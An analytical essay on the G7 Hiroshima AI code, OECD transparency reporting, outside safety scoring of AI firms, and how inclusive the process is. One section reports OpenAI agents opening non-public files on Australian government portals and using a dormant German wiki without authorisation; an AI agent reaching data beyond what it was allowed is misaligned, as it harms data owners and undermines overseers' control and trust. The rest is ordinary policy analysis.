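The OECD (2026) tested version 2.0 with organisations from seven countries before launching it on 28 May 2026. The questions now depend on an organisation's role, so a business that only uses another organisation's chatbot does not have to describe the chatbot's training data. Respondents can also refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

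The most useful change for readers is that several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo explain in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) that readers can see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

The OECD has already used this to study AI agents. Of the first 31 organisations to report under version 2.0, 26 build or deploy agents, according to Russo and Choi in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Twenty of the 26 report specific ways of identifying agents' risks, but only eight describe risk assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. These figures would have been hard to extract from the essays that companies wrote in 2025, but they are still counts of what companies say they do. Ticking a box takes less effort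 than writing a paragraph, and the OECD does not verify either kind of answer.

### Who has reported

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) presented the first 19 reports. Bogen and colleagues counted 24 by late November 2025, and the Indian firm Infosys added one more on 29 December. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the new questionnaire. It published 31 reports under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026, and its list had 35 by 30 November.

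Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names thirteen companies that had committed to take part by the framework's launch in February 2025. All thirteen submitted reports that year, although Amazon did not do so until the end of October, after the first deadline in April.

The pledges of May 2026 have gone less well so far. By 30 November only about twenty of the fifty-odd organisations had a report on the list. More may follow, because the OECD has moved the deadline for inclusion in its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not submitted a new report either, and their existing reports were all more than a year old. A gap that long is a ground for delisting, but in its announcements of version 2.0 the OECD says only that organisations are "invited" to update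 their reports each year.

The table shows the main frontier developers.

| Developer | Report under the first version | Report under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
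| xAI | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | No | No |

Only organisations from certain countries may report, which excludes Chinese developers but not Meta or xAI. Meta and xAI also signed the Seoul commitments, so they do not object to voluntary texts on principle.

Most of the organisations that do report are not frontier developers. They include the operator of the Paris metro, a marketplace for freelancers and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD wants such organisations to take part, and their reports may well be useful to their customers. But the growth from 25 reports to 35 is a poor measure of participation by the developers of "the most advanced AI systems", for whom the G7 wrote the code, because only about five of the 35 reports come from companies in the table. The French business site Alliancy, in *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour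 devenir un standard mondial*, had already called the first year's results modest for a G7 initiative.

### What researchers learned from the reports

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers along with people from civil society and large companies. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and received 110 responses. Researchers were the largest group. People who follow such channels probably know more about AI policy than most, but about half the respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in any detail.

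The researchers found the reports hard to compare. According to the study's annex, Anthropic's report is 10 pages long and Microsoft's is 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest combined the two roles or took another approach. A bank choosing between two suppliers might therefore have to compare one supplier's account of a specific model with the other's account of its ethics committee.

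About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and some gave a link instead of an answer. Linking saves work for a company that already publishes a lot, but it also lets the company change its report after attesting to it, by editing the linked page.

The researchers found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming but rarely gave results such as error rates. This was partly because the questions were often about whether an organisation did something, not how. But the researchers also noticed that some model developers with plenty of staff and intense public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and referred readers to their own policy documents. The researchers recommend that companies state which parts of a report an independent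 auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when they checked it and what they found.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all reported in 2025, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten co-authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The study discloses both facts. It also criticises large developers, which suggests that it did not favour the donors. Its more favourable finding, that writing a report helps a company internally, deserves more caution because it relies heavily on what participants said about themselves.

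The OECD's study *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) covers 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, while watermarks and similar tools were mostly pilot projects at larger firms. The Hiroshima code does not ask for thresholds, so these companies were reporting something they did for other reasons, most likely their own safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier reading of the first 19 reports, also found that companies were inconsistent in what they disclosed about training data.

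For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed 11 of the framework's first 19 participants about why they took part. Seven were Japanese companies and four were American, including OpenAI and Google (Ema Lab, University of Tokyo, 2025). In an article for the OECD's website, the researchers report that some companies wanted to influence future regulation or show that they were ready for it, while others wrote for business customers or students looking for a job. Many said that getting their legal, technical and policy staff to agree on an account of what the company does was as valuable as the published report.

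At a meeting in June 2025, the Tokyo researchers also presented a draft system for scoring the reports. Several participants objected strongly because they feared that some companies would tailor their reports to the scoring and others would decline to take part. The objection has some merit, since a company that volunteered an honest but mediocre report would get a poor mark, while Meta and xAI would get no mark at all. However, the participants also had an obvious interest in avoiding marks, and Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

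None of these studies compares what companies did before and after they began to report, or compares them with similar companies that did not take part. The interviews make it plausible that the questionnaire improves coordination inside a firm, but it is still unknown whether it leads to more testing or better security.

### Scoring from outside

Outside groups are not bound by participants' objections, and several have scored companies from public evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the commitments that seven companies first made to the Biden administration in July 2023, and that sixteen had made by the time of the study. They broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a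 little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. The researchers could only score what companies disclosed, and a security team has good reasons not to publish its arrangements. But a promise is of very little use to the public if outsiders cannot tell whether the company is keeping it. Much of action 6 of the Hiroshima code, on security, has the same problem.

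The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that the number of companies with one had more than doubled during the year. But METR counted twelve companies with a framework, so eight of the twenty signatories still had none ten months after the deadline.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) then assessed the quality of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate or specified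 the capabilities at which they would pause development.

The criteria go well beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 20 per cent does not mean that a company has broken 80 per cent of its promises. The missing pause thresholds are more serious, because without them nobody can tell whether a company has passed the point at which it promised to stop.

The most recent grades are in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in frontier development. The index uses US school letter grades. Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because of its wider range of tests and outside testers. Google DeepMind was also in the top three. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, which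 has signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, came last.

The index measures general safety practices, not whether companies keep particular promises, but it can be compared with the OECD's list. The three leaders all reported under the Hiroshima framework in 2025, while xAI and Mistral have never done so. This difference can't be credited to the framework, because companies that already do a lot of safety work have more to report and less to fear from reporting. Mistral's result also suggests that customers can learn very little about a company's practices from its signature.

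### OpenAI and the Australian files

In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. It told the government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later. The portal was one of at least five Australian federal and state government sites where OpenAI's agents reached public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026).

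An agent that opens files without permission is a good example of an unintended dangerous capability. Action 4 of the Hiroshima code, on sharing information with governments and others, clearly covers this kind of event.

But the action, according to its heading, is only to "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, and it has no deadline. OpenAI could say that a company should take the time to establish what happened before it alarms a government. Australia could answer that it needed to know at once which files the agent had seen. The code does not settle which of them is right. OpenAI probably complied with action 4 on 10 September, and a breach would be hard to show even if it had waited until December.

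OpenAI described in general terms how it decides what to disclose when it explained a different episode, in which its agents had used a dormant German wiki. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), the company said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported. It promised to write criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach. On 16 September it released a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, along with six reports that it described as an initial set. The earliest case dated from October 2025. The Standard notes that the company had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public.

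Action 4 is meant to encourage regular disclosure of this sort, and most developers offer less. But OpenAI decides which cases qualify and when to publish them, and it wrote the framework after a summer of incidents and press reports. Incident reporting had been part of the Hiroshima code for almost three years by then, so publicity seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the code did.

The OECD could ask OpenAI to explain the Australian incident in a further submission. It could also remove OpenAI from the brand page if the company's conduct contradicted its latest report, published on 2 October. Both steps are optional, and neither would have informed the Australian government sooner.

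The security firm Adaca analysed almost 4,800 Australian data-breach notifications from 2022 to mid-2026, Information Age reports. It found that government bodies took 108 days on average to notify the privacy regulator, while companies in eleven other industries took three days. The government has begun a rapid review of how organisations report cyber incidents involving AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic have welcomed clearer rules.

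### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

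Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace. It built the new policy around published roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on risk. The company still favours slowing down if others do the same. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development, and The Standard reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed it.

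Whether Anthropic's new policy fits the Seoul commitments depends on the part in question. Anthropic has a good defence on procedure, because it published the change and its reasons, as the commitments require of signatories that alter their approach.

Paragraph IV's promise to stop is harder to reconcile with the revision, because the promise has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and that its safeguards cannot bring the risk below its own threshold. If a competitor is about to finish a similar model, the February policy lets Anthropic carry on, even though paragraph IV requires it to stop.

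Anthropic could try to close the gap by defining its threshold in terms of the risk a model adds to what already exists. If a competitor's model already offers the same dangerous help, Anthropic's would add less risk and might stay below the threshold. The Seoul text is loose enough to allow this. But every developer in a close race could then reason the same way about the others, and the promise to stop would rarely apply to anyone. The governments in Seoul presented the promise as a limit, and it only works as one if it holds even when stopping means losing ground to competitors.

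So the revision conflicts with the substance of the Seoul promise, though Anthropic would not break that promise until it went ahead with a model above its own threshold. A company also deserves some credit for publishing a weaker policy it means to follow rather than keeping a stronger one it expects to abandon under pressure. Outsiders learned about the change in February and could criticise it before it mattered. However, the Seoul commitments named nobody to rule on whether such a revision is consistent with them, and the other signatories have little reason to raise the question, since most never specified when they would pause.

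### Do voluntary codes delay law?

Both cases strengthen the common objection that voluntary codes take the place of laws that would work better. A government can point to a code and say it has acted, and companies can say that legislation is now unnecessary.

Canada offers some support for this. Its government issued a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023 as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, but the code remained in place. The code did not cause the prorogation, but it may have made the loss of the bill easier to accept.

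The United States is a more important example. Congress never turned the companies' commitments to the Biden White House into law. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and three weeks later it signed another voluntary text, the White House accord. According to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026), the accord allows for its measures to become law eventually. It is hard to say that the accord delayed a law, though, because President Trump had rejected calls for guardrails on AI before he signed it, and the likely alternative was no federal rules.

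Defenders reply that voluntary codes prepare the way for laws, and their best evidence comes from California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to what companies promised in Seoul. In its findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators could write this duty quickly because companies had already shown that they could meet it, and so could hardly call it impossible.

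The California law also shows a drawback of building on a voluntary practice, since developers still write their own thresholds, as they do under the Seoul commitments. In September 2024, the governor had vetoed a stricter bill that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Voluntary frameworks seem to me to have partly made the later law possible and partly limited how strict it could be.

 

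In Europe, the law has influenced voluntary reports more than they have influenced the law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Hiroshima summit. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that companies' first Hiroshima reports emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to governance. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe a comparison by the French safety organisation CeSIA, which found that 80 per cent of the questions in version 2.0 touch on requirements in the EU regime. Of those, 58 per cent align strongly or partly, or a little under half of all the questions. A company can reuse much of its EU paperwork for its OECD report, which lets the public read a version of material that otherwise goes only to regulators.

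Asian governments have taken different approaches. Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process, passed an AI law in 2025 that requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms and contains no penalties for companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, includes fines, although the government promised a grace period before imposing them. In China, as Singer showed, an earlier industry pledge contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

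Companies have their own reasons to favor a common voluntary framework. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, writing in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), calls the growing patchwork of national rules a main obstacle to responsible use of AI. A legislator could take that as a reason to align national laws with the Hiroshima code or to pass fewer of them.

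The laws now in force give more support to the claim that voluntary codes can prepare the way for legislation than to the claim that they prevent it. California and China both turned voluntary practices into legal duties, and the EU passed its law while the G7 was promoting a code. The claim that codes prevent legislation holds up best where a government already had no wish to legislate, but there the code is more an excuse for not legislating than the reason for it.

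Laws may also fail to cover the cases that codes miss. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. An agent that reads government files without hurting anyone would probably fall outside that definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter limit of 72 hours, and lawyers will have to work out which incidents trigger it.

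## Who takes part and who does not

California's legislators answer to the voters who live under the state's AI law, but the Hiroshima code has no single group like those voters. Seven governments and the European Union wrote it, dozens of other governments have endorsed it, organisations from certain countries may report under it, and people everywhere live with the systems it covers. Claims about the code's inclusiveness often depend on which of these four groups the speaker means.

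### Four roles

The G7 members and the EU are still the code's only authors. Other governments can endorse the process by joining the Friends Group. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in the group in their January 2026 study. By March it had 66 members, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, found 69 countries and the EU on the ministry's August list. The 69 include the seven G7 states, so 62 other countries have endorsed a process whose main text they had no vote on.

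Endorsement commits a government to little. The Friends have met twice in Tokyo and announced an action plan there in March 2026, but they don't promise to make their companies follow the code. Companies and other organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which started with 16 members in February 2025 and had 52 by October 2026. CAIDP, itself a member, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and the UN Development Programme among the partners.

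The OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in an eligible jurisdiction, which has meant a member of the OECD or GPAI, or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. China is none of these. It endorsed the G20's 2019 AI principles, which draw on the OECD's, but doing so does not count as adhering to the recommendation. DeepSeek and Alibaba, both based in Hangzhou, therefore cannot report, however carefully they follow the code. Extending eligibility to every member of the Friends Group would not help them, because China is not a member of that group either.

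The exclusion may not be complete. Eligibility depends on where an organisation is based, and Singapore adheres to the recommendation, so a Chinese company's subsidiary there could plausibly apply. The subsidiary's report would be of limited use unless the parent company described how it trains and tests the models. China could also adhere to the recommendation, as Brazil and Egypt have done without joining the OECD, and its companies would then qualify.

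The nationality of the companies that have pledged to report is hard to establish. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune*, which relays Le Monde, says 56 new companies joined the process in May 2026, including Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Amazon. Clubic's *Ce que les sept grandes puissances numériques ont décidé à Paris* (2026) describes the 56 as French companies and organisations. Neither description is quite accurate, since Google, OpenAI and Amazon are American, and Google and OpenAI were already in the first wave of reports in April 2025. Most likely the total combines a large French contingent, recruited by the French presidency, with foreign companies that were renewing an earlier commitment.

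Decisions about advanced AI can affect countries whether or not they take part in the Hiroshima process. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending access for all its customers. The order affected customers in Canada and Germany as well as those in countries outside the Hiroshima process. Canada's government had helped write the code, but this gave it no say over who could use the models. Mark Carney, the prime minister, said the order showed a need to "build out and diversify".

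### Counting people

The UN's *World Population Prospects* of 2024 gives a world population of 8.23 billion for mid-2025. The seven G7 countries have about 790 million people, or 9.6 per cent of the total. If the EU's seat also represents its other 24 members, the G7 wrote the code on behalf of about 1.03 billion people, or 12.5 per cent.

The 38 countries that belonged to the OECD in 2025 have about 1.40 billion people, or 17 per cent of the world's population. That is a larger share than the G7's, and Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and South Korea account for more than half of the difference.

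India's membership greatly affects how much of the world's population the Friends Group can claim to represent. The fifty or so countries that joined early have around 41 per cent of the world's population with India and around 23 per cent without it. India has 1.46 billion people, slightly more than the whole OECD. Later members raise both percentages, but none could add as many people as India, since China is the only other country of that size.

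India's government supports the Hiroshima process and, as a member of the Friends Group, can speak at its meetings, so Indians are not entirely left out. But India did not help write the code, and declaring support afterwards gave it no power to change the text. Indians can reasonably be counted among the people whose governments accept the process, but the share of people whose governments set the rules is still between 10 and 13 per cent.

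A head count also assumes that governments represent their people. That is doubtful for Friends such as Vietnam, where one party has a monopoly on power, and would be for China if it joined. The UN's arrangements rest on the same assumption, so the problem gives little reason to prefer one forum over another.

### Counting developers

The code is addressed to companies, so its reach can also be measured by where those companies are based. There is no official list of frontier developers, but the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments are a usable stand-in. Thirteen are based in the G7, with eleven in the United States, Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France. Including OECD members adds Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and including Friends Group members adds G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The remaining three, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are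 Chinese and outside all three groups.

The Seoul list understates China's part in the industry, because the British and South Korean governments assembled it and few Chinese companies signed. Adding the seventeen original signatories of China's own industry commitments, three of which are also on the Seoul list, gives 34 companies, half of them Chinese. The table compares groupings, some of them hypothetical, by population and by their companies on each list.

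| Countries included | Share of world population | Companies on the Seoul list (of 20) | Companies on both lists combined (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 10% | 13 | 13 |
| OECD | 17% | 15 | 15 |
| Friends Group, early members | About 41% | 17 | 17 |
| Friends Group, early members without India | About 23% | 17 | 17 |
| G7 plus India | 27% | 13 | 13 |
| G7 plus China | 27% | 16 | 30 |
| Every country except the United States | 96% | 9 | 23 |

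Admitting either India or China would raise the G7's share of the world's population to about 27 per cent. China would also add three developers from the Seoul list and seventeen from the combined list, while India would add none from either. India does have developers, such as Sarvam, but including them would not change the comparison much.

The two measures differ most in the last row. A forum of every country except the United States would represent 96 per cent of humanity, and almost anyone would call it more inclusive than the G7, but it would lack the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The G7 represents a tenth of the world's people and includes the home governments of most of the companies that signed at Seoul.

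Both company lists are crude, because they count 01.AI and OpenAI equally and include businesses such as IBM and Huawei that do far more than train models. Weighting companies by the strength of their models would probably raise the G7's share, since it is home to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Chan calls three of the most powerful AI companies. Weighting them by how many people can download and run their models would raise China's share, because DeepSeek and Alibaba release model weights. The G7's share of developers is therefore high on any sensible measure, but much less certain than its share of population.

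Within the G7, the developers are also concentrated in one country. The United States has 44 per cent of the group's population and eleven of its thirteen Seoul signatories. If the other six members set a rule without the United States, it would cover Cohere, Mistral and whatever American companies do in those six countries.

The developers invited to the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026 seemed more evenly spread across countries. Chan names nine whose heads were due to attend a working lunch on AI. They were the three leading developers, Cohere, Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and the British company Synthesia. The list included at least one company from every G7 country and none from elsewhere. Several of the nine are small or make specialised products, so nationality seems to have mattered at least as much as being at the frontier.

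At the lunch, companies also tried to influence who makes the rules, rather than only reporting under rules that governments write. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance that would set rules for AI. Nothing binding came of it, but the two companies put their proposal directly to the G7's leaders, which most governments have had no chance to do.

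### The UN's count of 118

Critics of small forums are most likely to cite a figure from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose expert members served in a personal capacity. The report sampled seven international AI initiatives and counted how many each country was party to. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none.

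The seven initiatives were:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019);
- the G20 AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- the GPAI ministerial declaration (2022);
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023), from the first international AI summit;
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024), from the second.

A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text. Membership of the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough. Participation varied greatly by region. All 29 countries in the UN's group of Western European and other states were party to at least one initiative, as were 22 of the 23 in Eastern Europe. But 48 of 54 African countries were party to none, as were 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

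The advisory body left UN texts out of its count, namely UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. This was reasonable because the Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, so including them would have made every UN member party to at least one text and reduced the 118 to zero. The count therefore covers only forums outside the UN, and doesn't mean that 118 countries have had no part in any international text on AI. It also leaves out regional initiatives, so an African country may have helped shape the African Union's AI strategy and still appear among the 118.

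The choice of sample almost guaranteed the finding that seven countries are party to all seven initiatives. One of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers, which only G7 countries can endorse, so the number could not have been higher. Without that statement, it rises only to nine, because two countries outside the G7 had endorsed the other six. The concentration at the top is therefore real, even if the exact number is partly an artefact of the sample. The number of countries party to none would still be 118, since every G7 country is party to the other six.

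A more serious objection is that the experts counted states rather than people. India, China, Indonesia and Brazil all belong to the G20, so none of them is among the 118. Comparing the signatory lists with the UN's population figures suggests that the 118 countries make up 61 per cent of UN members but only around 30 per cent of the world's people. That is still well over two billion people, three times the population of the G7. But the count does not show that the seven initiatives together exclude most of humanity. The G7's share of the world's population would support that claim only about the G7.

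The definition of a party also gives different roles equal weight. A country scores one point for sitting in the Council of Europe's drafting group, where it helped write a treaty, and one point for endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which mostly meant accepting an invitation and agreeing to a text. The count is therefore better for identifying countries with no role than for measuring the influence of the other 75.

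The sample ends in May 2024, and the advisory body has not repeated the count, but researchers still use it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the 2024 report to argue that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important collaborations. If an updated count included the Friends Group, it would probably find fewer than 118 countries taking part in no initiative, because the group has members such as Vietnam and Thailand that had endorsed none of the seven texts. It would be a poorer measure of whether those countries had gained any influence, because joining the Friends Group is one of the easiest ways to take part.

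### Two items on 20 October 2026

Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI and digital technology, hosted an online meeting of G7 ministers in October 2026. The G7 members, the EU and the OECD discussed the security of frontier AI models. For the other agenda item, protecting children and teenagers online, France also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. 春夏冬 describes the meeting based on the results that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the next day, along with a provisional Japanese translation of the chair's statement.

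The five guest countries have a combined population of about 1.9 billion. They joined the discussion of children's safety but not the one on frontier AI. Counting the whole EU, the governments in the first discussion represented about 36 per cent of humanity, and those in the second represented 12.5 per cent.

According to the chair's statement, the item on frontier AI covered cyberattacks, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks before and after release, and how G7 members could share information about incidents. The French presidency recognised that frontier models are developed and used across borders and have effects across them, so their risks are global. In the same statement, it stressed the G7's "unique role" as a place for like-minded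 countries to coordinate.

South Korea's absence from the frontier AI item is the hardest to explain. It is an OECD member with two companies on the Seoul list, and its government helped launch the Seoul commitments. Secrecy might be a reason to keep some details of incidents or dangerous capabilities within a small group, but the ministers wanted to draw on an international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies, to which both South Korea and Kenya belong. France invited these two governments to discuss children online, but the G7 did not include them when it discussed using their technical work on frontier AI.

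Earlier guest lists varied with the presidency. In December 2025 the ministers of the G7 (2025) welcomed only South Korea to Montréal. France invited Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland to Paris in May 2026, where secure AI was one of four themes, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Japan's representative there, Noriko Horiuchi, called for more developing countries in the Friends Group, and the ministers' declaration welcomed the group's expansion. But the G7 has been more willing to add endorsers than to include them in its discussions. At the October 2026 meeting, none of the four developing countries present took part in the item on frontier AI.

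### The high-level group

The chair's statement also suggested a dedicated high-level group on frontier AI. The G7 already has four groups that deal with parts of the subject: a digital and technology working group, a working group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a cyber group that reports to foreign ministries. The new group would connect them, particularly during serious, fast-moving incidents. Canada had been considering a similar idea. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to other governments about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

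Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* presented the October meeting as an agreement to strengthen cooperation. Le Hénanff later gave the French Senate a less encouraging account, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which cites Politico Europe. At ministerial meetings in September and October, she had sought commitments to the high-level group. She wanted the group to test advanced models and share information on incidents. The United States would not join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for its assessment. France therefore published a presidency summary, which did not need every member's approval.

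Le Hénanff's version is more convincing, because she ran the negotiations and had no obvious reason to exaggerate her failure. It also fits the chair's cautious statement that members had been able to consider several options. An anonymous White House official told Politico Europe that the French proposal was vague and could create unnecessary bureaucracy, and pointed to President Trump's own Super Intelligence Force. France intends to resume the talks in December.

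On 9 November President Macron brought together a different group, made up of governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, to call for independent assessments and better incident reporting. The developers agreed to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), but the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part. Finland, which is outside the G7, backed the declaration, and other countries can still do so.

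These governments joined a text that France had initiated, so the appeal more clearly broadens who endorses such texts than who writes them. That could change in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI near the top of the agenda, and China, India and Brazil would have to agree to anything the G20 issued by consensus.

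## The case for rule-making by small groups

The Japanese government defends the Hiroshima code as a first step towards worldwide rules. *The Hiroshima AI Process* (Government of Japan, 2024) describes the G7's texts as a foundation for "inclusive global governance on AI", for which the group would then seek wider support. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, says in the article that finishing the whole framework in only seven months mattered greatly. "Speed is of the essence here", he argues, because the technology is moving so fast.

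The G7's leaders also presented the work as benefiting outsiders. Their October 2023 statement promised benefits "for the common good worldwide", including in developing economies. When Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group in May 2024, he said its members would cooperate so that people everywhere could benefit from safe AI, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024).

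Two legal scholars in Japan, Habuka and Socol de la Osa, argue in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025) that the G7 in particular should set such codes. Most of the companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries, and common rules would save them the cost of complying with several different sets. The seven countries also take part in all the other major initiatives on AI. They are all democracies, while the UN and the AI summits include undemocratic governments.

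The argument has five premises:

1. A few states host most frontier developers, so an agreement among those states reaches most of the systems that matter.
2. A small group can agree sooner than a large one.
3. States with shared values can write more exact rules.
4. Early rules make everyone safer, including people whose governments had no say.
5. The group can admit other countries later.

If all five are true, holding out for a universal agreement would leave people exposed to danger for longer and gain outsiders little.

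### Hosting the developers

According to *New Multilateralism* (2021), the political economist Miles Kahler coined the term minilateralism in 1992 for cooperation among a few states. The journalist Moisés Naím made the term popular. In his 2009 essay *Minilateralism*, he proposed inviting "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a problem. He called this the magic number, which varies by problem. It was about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, and 21 for nuclear proliferation, which covered the official and unofficial nuclear powers and several other concerned states.

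Naím's method would not select the G7, however. The United States and China together host 28 of the 34 developers that signed the Seoul or the Chinese commitments, while the whole G7 hosts 13. Someone looking for the smallest group with the largest impact would start with those two countries and might add Britain for Google DeepMind. Naím also chose some countries because a problem affects them. His group for African poverty included both donors and the sub-Saharan countries most in need.

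Defenders can reply that a group also has to be able to agree, and that Washington and Beijing were unlikely to write a joint code in 2023. In an early response to Naím, summarised in Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that no institution without China, India, Russia and Brazil could fully deal with the biggest international problems, but that some of these countries disagreed fundamentally with the established powers.

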